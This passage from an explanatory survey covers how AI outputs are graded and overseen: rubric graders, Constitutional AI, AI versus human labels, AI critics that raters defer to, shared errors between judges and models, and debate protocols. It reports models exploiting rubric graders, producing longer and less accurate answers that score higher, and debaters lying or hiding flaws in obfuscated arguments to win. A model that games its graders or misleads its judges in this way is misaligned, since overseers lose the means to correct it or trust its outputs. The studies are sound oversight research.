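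Results improved by up to 6% on one measure of search quality, compared with training on a pass or fail. It is hard to say how much the experts contributed, because the reward combined the rubric with an automatic check for passages containing a known answer, and was also much finer than a pass or fail. A question adds nothing to training when all eight attempts at it get the same reward. With pass or fail, rewards differed between attempts for only 6.5% of questions, compared with 44% for the combined reward. A finer scale might have helped even if non-experts had written its criteria.

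Applying a rubric can be cheap too. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attached a simple classifier to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it using GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. A model trained against this grader scored 0.643 on a science rubric, up from 0.232 before training. A model trained against an eight-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.594, and the grading took 10.7 times as long. GPT-4o also did the final scoring, but in a blind comparison research team members preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72 of 100 cases.

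This grader learned from yes-or-no verdicts, which worked badly for Ye and Benton. It may have done better because it judged one written criterion at a time, so the rubric already contained the reasons. As in the story experiments, agreement with the expert imperfectly predicted how well a grader would work in training. An eight-billion-parameter version of the classifier matched GPT-4o's verdicts slightly better, but the model trained against it scored only 0.506. That classifier seems to have given too many answers nearly the same high score.

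A rubric's quality depends heavily on who writes it and what they know. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a finding that human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones when the same model applied them. Yet Goel and colleagues' experts considered 84% of the model-written criteria necessary for a good plan. The model that wrote those criteria was given the published paper, so it could draw on work that experts had already done.

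*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses existing expert work in another way. The researchers generated rubrics that separated expert writing from a model's writing and revised them until they could no longer find a clear difference. They acknowledge that the rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't yet fully capture what makes expert writing good.

### Satisfying the rubric with a worse answer

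Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways that training against a rubric can go wrong, the first being that the grader misapplies the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions and examined the criteria that the grader newly marked as met. With a weak grader, a panel of three models unanimously rejected 39% of these new passes in medicine early in training, and 65% by the end. Often the criterion asked for two things and the answer gave only one. With a stronger grader, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

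In the second, the grader applies the rubric correctly and the answers still get worse. When the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model's medical answers to those of the model trained with the stronger grader for 78% of questions. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers for 86%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, which are much easier to list than every way an answer might mislead.

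*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital at once. An answer that omits this but meets six others scores 60%, while an answer that includes it and meets two others scores 30%. In the experiments, training raised a small model's score on the usual rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

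Shorter answers hardly helped. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer got credit only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also listed faults that would cancel a whole group's credit, raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the grader read the original list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40% of the loss. That is closer to what Ye and Benton's expert did when it wrote a critique of the whole story before choosing a number. An overall score can give enough weight to a single fatal mistake, but the person relying on it can't easily see how the grader reached it.

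## AI labels and AI critics in place of human raters

When a language model grades answers against a rubric, nobody has to read the answers during training, but any mistakes in these AI labels go directly into the training signal. Developers can instead have a person judge the answers with help from a model, such as an AI critic that points out faults. The person can overrule the model but still has to spend time on every verdict.

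### A written constitution instead of harm labels

Anthropic replaced part of its human labelling with AI labels in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without asking people which of its answers were harmful. They wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, called the list a constitution, and used it as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies.
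2. The software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer by that principle, then rewrite it. This step repeats several times with other principles.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model on the final rewrites.
4. The second model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI judge picks the better one according to a principle.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these AI choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning.

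In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model's critique describes this as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and its rewrite advises against it.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human harm labels. The AI labels may not account for all of this preference. The earlier assistants had learned to be evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and in the new comparison the researchers told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

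The method also makes the objective easier to inspect and change. Anyone can read ten principles, while tens of thousands of labels are hard to summarise, and developers can change a principle without collecting new labels. But a short principle can be interpreted in different ways. The model in training learns to satisfy the AI judge's reading of words like "harmful", which may differ from what the people who wrote the principle meant.

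### Human and AI labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested AI labels against human labels on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues had not done. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They took existing sets of paired answers that people had compared and had PaLM 2, a language model, compare the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI choices, then used each to train a small language model. Human evaluators judged the results.

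| Result, according to human evaluators | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. However, a reply can be harmless because it contains very little, and the evaluators did not rate these replies for usefulness.

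Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices and a human label $0.67 at the rates of Google's labelling service. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $6,000 with AI labels and $67,000 with human labels. The human price covers reading about 300 words and choosing between two summaries, but not training the raters.

The best AI labels for summaries agreed with the human labels 78% of the time. People agreed with each other 73–77% of the time, but Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human rater was confident, which raised its score. Agreement of this kind shows that a model can stand in for an ordinary rater, but not that the rater is right. The researchers still considered trained human experts the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

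They also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored every answer during training. Annotators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those produced using a reward model trained on the same small labeller's choices. Because the labeller judges what the model writes now, its scores don't go out of date as a reward model's do. In the dialogue version, the labeller and the model in training started out as the same model, and training still helped, with evaluators preferring the trained model's replies 66% of the time.

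### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

These experiments and their prices are now dated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers later used AI judges to evaluate finished models and to apply rubrics where no checkable answer exists. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats an AI label as a possibly biased substitute for a human one. On that view, developers need to know how closely the two match and how any bias affects the model they train.

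AI labels have become much cheaper. Xie and colleagues, who trained small rubric graders in 2026, paid about half a cent per answer to use GPT-4o. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) paid their raters $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, a three-minute judgement costs about 75 cents, roughly 150 times as much as using GPT-4o. The tasks differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

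At half a cent each, 100,000 AI labels cost $500, so price hardly matters anymore to developers who can afford a training run. The accuracy of the labels matters much more, and so does knowing where human time could still improve them.

### Critics that help a person decide

A critic saves a rater time only if checking its reports is quicker than finding the faults unaided. Suppose a program has three bugs, and a rater needs two minutes to check each reported fault. If a cautious critic reports four faults, two of them real, the rater can check them all in eight minutes. If another critic reports 15 faults, including all three bugs, checking them all takes half an hour, and a rater who gives up after ten minutes may have checked only false alarms.

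A rater can also accept the critic's reports without checking them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant. If they do, their labels only repeat the AI's judgment, though the developers are still paying for human raters.

In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model it built to look for bugs in code. According to Shi and colleagues, individual people judged more accurately with CriticGPT's help, but a person and the critic together were no more accurate than the critic alone.

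Shi and colleagues ran a much broader test in the summer of 2026, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. In all, 416 people made 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question without help, and three more with each of two kinds of help:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each.
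- Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The most common answer among the three raters was right 62.5% of the time when they worked without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks.

The averages hide that assistance made committees less accurate on questions the model got wrong, where people are most needed. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with Sonnet's help. On those that Gemini got wrong, its help lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Committees improved on questions that the model already got right, where a human check adds nothing.

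In one example, a user asked which of several statements about eating disorders matched their demographic, and the assistant chose one that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet suggested both "deceptive" and "not deceptive" as possible labels, and its argument for the second was that the assistant really had no such information. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions chose "not deceptive".

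Offering alternatives did little to prevent deference. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. Splitting questions into subtasks sometimes left people little to do. Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about cultural knowledge. On some datasets, raters took much longer with help but were not consistently more accurate.

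The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers recruited raters for each condition separately instead of assigning them at random, and tested each kind of help with only one model. The assistants also could not search the web on factual questions, which may explain some of the damage there, where accuracy on one set fell by 26 points with Sonnet's candidates. Still, both kinds of help reduced the number of useful corrections by similar amounts.

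AI help may work better if it leaves out the model's conclusion. In an earlier fact-checking study that Shi and colleagues cite, raters relied on the model more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. Debate, in which a critic argues against another model before a judge, is another way to show a person the evidence.

### Combining separate human and AI ratings

Developers can keep human raters from deferring to models by having people and models judge separately, then combining their ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two ways to do this. People and models can both rate every item, or a rule can decide who rates which items.

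In 2023, Lee and colleagues tried the simplest way to combine human and AI labels, training one reward model on both. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when only human labels were used, a difference that could be due to chance. Other researchers have since studied how to combine many AI labels with a few good human ones, and the 2026 survey reports that they can guarantee recovering human preferences in their theoretical setting. Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 100,000 answers, but people who check a random 1,000 approve only 72%. Developers then know that the judge is about eight points too generous on average, but not which of the unchecked answers it should have rejected.

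Shi and colleagues worked on that second problem. Unassisted committees and Sonnet had similar accuracy but made partly different mistakes:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions. A perfect chooser, who always took the right answer when either side had it, would add the 12.7% that only the people got right and reach 78.0%. In general, the most that choosing can gain over the better of the two sources is

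maximum gain = min{share only people get right, share only the model gets right}

In practice, any method for combining people's answers with a model's has to choose between them without knowing which is right. One rule that Shi and colleagues tried was based on how much the three people agreed with each other and how much five answers sampled from Sonnet agreed. They used training questions to estimate how well this agreement predicted correctness, and the rule then picked the side more likely to be right. The table gives its accuracy on test questions.

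| What the judge decides | Sonnet | Three people | Combination | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which statements about a culture are true | 72.8% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Facts that require a web search | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 53.4% | 46.1% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| Whether a robot should refuse a task | 78.3% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Whether a message is deceptive | 46.6% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
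| Reasoning puzzles | 49.2% | 39.9% | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| Fairness questions about law and medicine | 84.5% | 37.9% | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| All eight datasets | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

On the eighth dataset, where the judge looks for suspicious behaviour in an AI agent's work, the combination gained less than a point over Sonnet. The clearest gains were on the two factual datasets. On the robot tasks, the people's answers alone would have worked better than the combination. Across 260 settings that varied the dataset, method and model, combining the two sources scored an average of 0.3 points below the better source alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results.

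The overall gain of about one point is expensive. If each judgement takes two minutes, having three people judge each of 1,000 questions takes 100 hours in total and costs $1,500 at $15 an hour. That yields nine or ten more correct answers, at around $160 each. Another rule called for human judgements only when Sonnet's own answers disagreed too much, on fewer than one question in ten. It gained 0.7 points for about $144, or some $20 per extra correct answer, though a gain that small could be due to chance.

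The available gain also depends on the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because a nearly perfect source leaves little to correct. On one rejected task, finding backdoors hidden in code, the model scored 95.8%. On tasks like that, people could correct only a few AI labels in a hundred, and developers would have to find them among the rest.

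### Mistakes that the judge shares with the model

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet and the people were both wrong on 22% of questions. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%, the product of their error rates (0.375 × 0.347). No rule for choosing between their answers can help with these questions. Shared mistakes also limit training when one model judges another, and there the overlap between the two models' mistakes matters more than the judge's overall accuracy.

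Suppose a model makes 100 serious mistakes in 1,000 answers, and a judge overlooks 10% of serious mistakes on a standard test. If the judge's oversights are unrelated to the model's weaknesses, it will catch about 90 of the 100, and training can reduce those. A judge trained on data similar to the model's might overlook 60 of the 100, even if it has the same test score. Those 60 earn as much reward as good answers, so training does not discourage them and may make them more common.

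More labels from the same AI judge won't reveal the errors it makes consistently, because averaging removes only errors that vary, as with panels of human judges. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 reason about each pair of summaries several times and averaged the verdicts. Using 16 attempts instead of four changed its agreement with people by at most 0.4 points, and in every setting the average agreed with people less often than a single careful attempt did. Bai and colleagues found a small benefit from averaging five attempts. On unsafe robot tasks, however, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right.

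Researchers can sometimes cancel a consistent bias if they know about it. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, so they had it judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This works for order because anyone can swap two summaries, but nobody knows what to swap when the judge has a false belief about medicine.

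### Measuring the overlap

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA. An obvious measure is how often two models agree, but two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. CAPA subtracts the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

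CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right on 64% by chance. They would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if their answers differed. CAPA doesn't, and it also accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

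Goel and colleagues used it in three experiments. In the first, nine models judged whether 39 models had answered difficult exam questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71% of answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a large Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Developers who trained on these judgments would reward the worse model's answers more often.

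The second experiment trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two were less alike (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Its existing knowledge sometimes let it recover from the smaller model's mistakes. On questions that the small model got wrong, but that the large one could answer after training on correct labels, the large model still scored 71.9% after training on the small model's labels. It scored 42.2% on questions that only the small model could answer. If neither model can answer a question, neither the large model's existing knowledge nor the labels will supply the answer.

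For the third, the researchers compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If that continues, using a judge from another company will help less and less. The evidence is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. Shi and colleagues' newer results are consistent with this finding, though they cover only one pair of models. In those results, the correlation between the questions Sonnet got right and those Gemini got right was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a human committee.

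### Human raters share biases too

One reply is that people are no more independent than models. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that recruiters favour candidates with skills like their own, and that human raters sometimes favour long answers, as AI judges do. For summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment, adjusting for length roughly halved the advantage of both kinds of training, so the human evaluators had probably been rewarding length too.

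Adding more human raters doesn't always help. In Shi and colleagues' study, single raters were right 60% of the time on questions about cultures, and committees of three were right 71% of the time. On questions about deception, the figures were 46% and 47%, and on questions about fairness, a committee did no better than one person. On both topics, the raters evidently made the same mistakes as each other.

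The reply is a good argument against treating human labels as the truth, but a weaker one against buying them at all. To catch a model's mistakes, a rater needs blind spots that differ from the model's, even if other people share them. Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on 25.1% of the test questions, while a model and a human committee were both wrong on 21–22%. The committee could therefore help correct three or four more questions in every hundred than a second model could, despite being less accurate than either model. Much of that benefit could be lost if people saw the model's answer first.

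## How debate is meant to shorten the human's work

A person who works with a single AI critic has to decide whether each reported fault is real, and no one else in that arrangement gains anything by exposing a false alarm. Debate adds a model that does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models against each other in a game with a human judge:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer.
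2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Neither model lists everything about the two places, because the exchange stays on the one point that could still change the decision. Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

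People need to judge debates only during training, because afterwards developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues call central and leave to experiments to test.

### One path through the argument

Suppose Alice's answer depends on five claims, each of those on five more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has 5⁶ = 15,625 claims, the same as the number of people in the bottom row of the HCH tree described earlier. Each is simple enough for a person to check in 15 minutes. For the answer and each claim above the bottom level, someone also has to check that the five claims below it would support it if true. That adds 3,906 checks of five minutes each, so checking the whole argument takes about 4,200 hours.

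In a debate, Alice states her five claims and Bob picks the one he considers weakest. Alice supports that claim with five more, and Bob picks again. After six choices they reach a single final claim. The judge spends 45 minutes checking that claim and the six steps leading to it.

The judge would learn almost nothing from checking one bottom claim at random. If exactly one of the 15,625 claims were false, a random check would almost certainly miss it. Checking the claim Bob chose is informative only because Bob wants to win and would have led the judge to a false claim if he could. The result therefore depends heavily on Bob's skill. If he picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level, he reaches the false claim in only 53% of debates.

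Alice also has to commit to her claims before Bob chooses. In a small test by Irving and colleagues that used an image classifier as the judge, the honest side won 89% of games when the liar had to name a false answer in advance and 74% when the liar could keep changing it.

To see how much the method could do in principle, they replaced the person with a simple computer program. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one more than there really are. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up.

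In general, a judge whose working time grows only as a power of the question's length can use debate to settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with similarly limited memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computation. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true count for each half to pick the right one, and no real model could work that out for much larger numbers.

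### Limiting the models' work as well as the judge's

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest model no longer needs unlimited computation. It does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work.

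In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes T steps and each question put to a person has length l, then, up to constant factors,

honest model's work = T × log T

judge's work = l × log T

human judgements = a fixed number

The researchers had legal contracts in mind, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert who labels contracts for training would have to read every line. If Bob, one of the debaters, points to a doubtful passage, a person reads the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

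People often disagree about such passages, so the researchers also worked out a version of debate that allows for disagreement. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out for a flaw in its method. She has to state what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

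How close it has to be depends on a number K, which measures how far small errors about human opinion can shift the final answer. With K = 1, errors of up to one percentage point at every step shift the probability of the final answer by less than one point. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the saving disappears in the worst case, where K is proportional to T.

The fixed number of human judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling a single disputed step takes about 20 million judgements and guarantees only that the honest side wins 60% of the time. Constants like these usually come from keeping a proof simple, and a practical version would need far fewer judgements. But any version needs many more raters to measure agreement more precisely. Telling 75% agreement from 65% takes about 70 raters, while telling 75% from 74% takes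 about 7,200.

In this theory, human judgement is a black box whose answers define what is correct. The models have to predict those answers accurately as they work, and human time counts only the answers the judge asks for. The theory covers only work that people could have checked themselves by reading all of it carefully enough.

### Counting what the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's work by what they call *Debate Query Complexity*. For a yes-or-no question f, DQC(f) is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question's input or the debate transcript, to be sure of the right answer. The honest side must be able to win whatever its opponent does, and the transcript can be any length.

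For example, Alice claims that all eight boxes on a checklist are ticked, and Bob denies it. Bob names a box, which takes three bits because 2³ = 8. The judge reads those three bits and the box itself, which is one more bit, and decides for Bob if the box is empty. The judge therefore reads four bits instead of eight. With 1,048,576 boxes, the judge would read only 21 bits.

The main bounds concern an input of n bits. Some refer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates.

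| Kind of question | Bits the judge must read |
|---|---|
| The answer can depend on every bit of the input | DQC(f) ≥ log₂ n |
| A circuit of depth D computes the answer | DQC(f) ≤ D + 1 |
| A circuit with s gates computes the answer | DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3 |
| Any question in PSPACE/poly | DQC(f) ≤ a constant × log n |

The lower bound on how many bits the judge must read comes from counting the places the judge could look. The first reading is always in the same place, the second is in one of two places depending on the first bit, the third is in one of four, and so on. A judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. All n bits of the input must be reachable, so 2^ℓ must be greater than n. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

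For the bound with s gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then its output and its two inputs. PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice for each input length, is exactly the set of questions for which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with log n.

The researchers conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 readings, however complex the problem, but that figure is the lower bound. The guarantee is 23 readings if the circuit has as many gates as the input has bits, and 63 if it has the cube of that number. Both are very small compared with a million bits.

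It is harder to say how many minutes the judge takes to read one bit, which might be a tick on a form or a lawyer's opinion on whether a clause is ambiguous. In this model the judge reads every bit correctly and applies the rule without mistakes, and both debaters have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computation and questions about human values among the problems still to be solved.

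### Flaws that neither model can find

Real debaters are limited, which creates what the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice argues that a drug is safe, using thousands of small claims about chemistry. Bob knows of a trial in which the drug harmed people, so he is sure that one of her claims is false. But they all look plausible to him, so he can't tell which. He has to guess which claim to challenge, the judge ends up examining a true one, and Alice wins. She may not know where the flaw is either.

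The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about any honest argument that is long enough. Bob could perhaps examine every bottom claim if there were only 15,625, but with 99 parts at each of six levels there would be about 941 billion. Doubly-efficient debate could still reduce the human's share to a single judgement, but the models would have to work through the whole tree.

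Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*, in which one model, the prover, splits a claim into parts and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), this method avoids obfuscated arguments if the problem can be split in a stable way, so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, but that reply may depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways, which could make it hard to learn in training.

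Li and colleagues designed a successor for the same class of problems without these two weaknesses. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that part.

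In their example, Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If she says that 66 do when most don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding an error by picking one of those papers at random, even if he knows nothing about them. If she says that only 50 do, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so she isn't allowed to make an argument that close.

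The measure of sensitivity, ρ, generalises this. Bob gives each part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and

ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

where q is the number of parts. With 66 claimed papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, so ρ = 66/17, or about 4. If Bob picks parts in proportion to their weights, he hits a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance that he catches a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and 99 parts per level, this gives:

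| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 25% | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1.6% | 191 |
| 6 | 941 billion | 0.02% | 12,300 |

Debate saves an enormous amount of work compared with checking everything. But a person judges the end of each debate, and 12,300 judgements of 15 minutes each take about 3,100 hours. The incentive against lying also becomes very weak, because in the worst case a model that lies about a six-level argument loses only one debate in 4,096, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in training. The method looks much more practical for arguments with one or two levels.

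It doesn't help with an argument in which every part has to be true, such as a mathematical proof, because ρ then equals the number of parts. In the tree with five claims at each level, ρ⁶ is 5⁶ = 15,625, so Bob might as well check every claim at the bottom.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better than ρᵈ checks, counting both Bob's checks and the judge's. This is compatible with the 20 or so readings in the theory of query complexity, because that theory assumes Bob already knows where the flaw is. If Bob can predict human verdicts well, he could try thousands of paths himself and call the judge only when he finds something wrong, but then an error in his predictions could hide a flaw from the judge altogether.

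*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols that need only one model, which saves the compute an opponent would use. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result stays correct when a small share of the answers are wrong, or if the answers have a mathematical structure that human opinions presumably lack. Someone also has to lay out the whole computation at the start, whereas in debate Alice can split her argument as she goes.

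### Judges who make mistakes

All these results assume that a human verdict on a small enough question is correct, at least on average. Irving and colleagues already had doubts about this. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. A judge may have to rule on one line of a proof that uses terms they have never heard of, or follow a debate of 100 statements while able to keep only three in mind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe, and it has to assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.

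Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put the judge's errors into the mathematics. They study one model that defends a claim while a person checks details of it, so there is no opponent to find the weak point. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after a failed one. Given limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly, they prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does. A true claim gets through with at least the probability

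(a₁ × h₁) × (a₂ × h₂) × … × (a_k × h_k)

where aᵢ is the chance that the model answers adequately in round i, and hᵢ is the chance that the person then checks correctly.

Adding checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a false claim would be wrong in at least 100 of 400 places, and the person gets 1% of checks wrong. The false claim passes a random check at most 76% of the time, so 11 checks reduce its chance of passing to at most 5%. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim passes all 11 about 90% of the time.

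Now suppose the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and that if the claim is false, only one of the 400 places has a conflict. A random check finds it once in 400 tries, while the person makes a mistake once in 100. The limits now allow a false claim to pass every check, so no number of random checks gives a guarantee. Fallible judges can rely on sampling only when a false claim is wrong in many places, a condition much like the stability that Li and colleagues require.

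Zhang and colleagues also modelled how effort, expertise and tiredness affect a person's checks. In one example, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication met their standard, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort did not. They assumed the difficulty of each task and used a second model in place of the person in their simulations, so they did not measure real people's error rates. The theory applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, and it has no obvious way to count errors when the judge has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

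### A predictor in place of the judge

If training needs 100,000 debates and each takes a person 45 minutes, the total is 75,000 hours, which costs $7.5 million at $100 an hour. The unaided expert in the first example cost $5 million. Debate lets the expert judge work they couldn't have judged at all, but it doesn't make each judgement cheap. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate might struggle to compete with methods that need no human input.

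They proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. They expected the predictor to need less data than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. People would also judge some of these debates to measure how well the predictor's verdicts match their own. Judging 2% of the debates would take them 1,500 hours.

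This predictor is a reward model, so it brings back the risk of over-optimisation, because debaters could learn to use any argument that it overrates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) noted that a reward model makes the black box at the centre of their theory unreliable, and they left open whether debate still works when some of the black box's answers are wrong. There is also some doubt about whether debate helps an artificial judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got mixed results when weaker models replaced human judges.

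Bob can object when Alice uses a misleading argument, but his objection helps him only if the predictor gives it the weight that a person would. Otherwise, he does better by using the same kind of argument himself. Over-optimisation would then be harder to notice than in ordinary RLHF, because when copies of one model play both sides, each side wins half the debates on average, however bad the arguments get. To detect it, developers would have to keep paying people to judge some of the debates.

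## Debates judged by people and by weaker AI models

Developers could also have an existing language model judge each debate instead of using a trained predictor, which would cut the cost of judging from about $75 per debate to a cent or less. But the argument for debate is that a person who can't judge an answer unaided may still be able to judge a dispute about it. A weaker model might not be able to, or might do so only until the debaters learn to mislead it.

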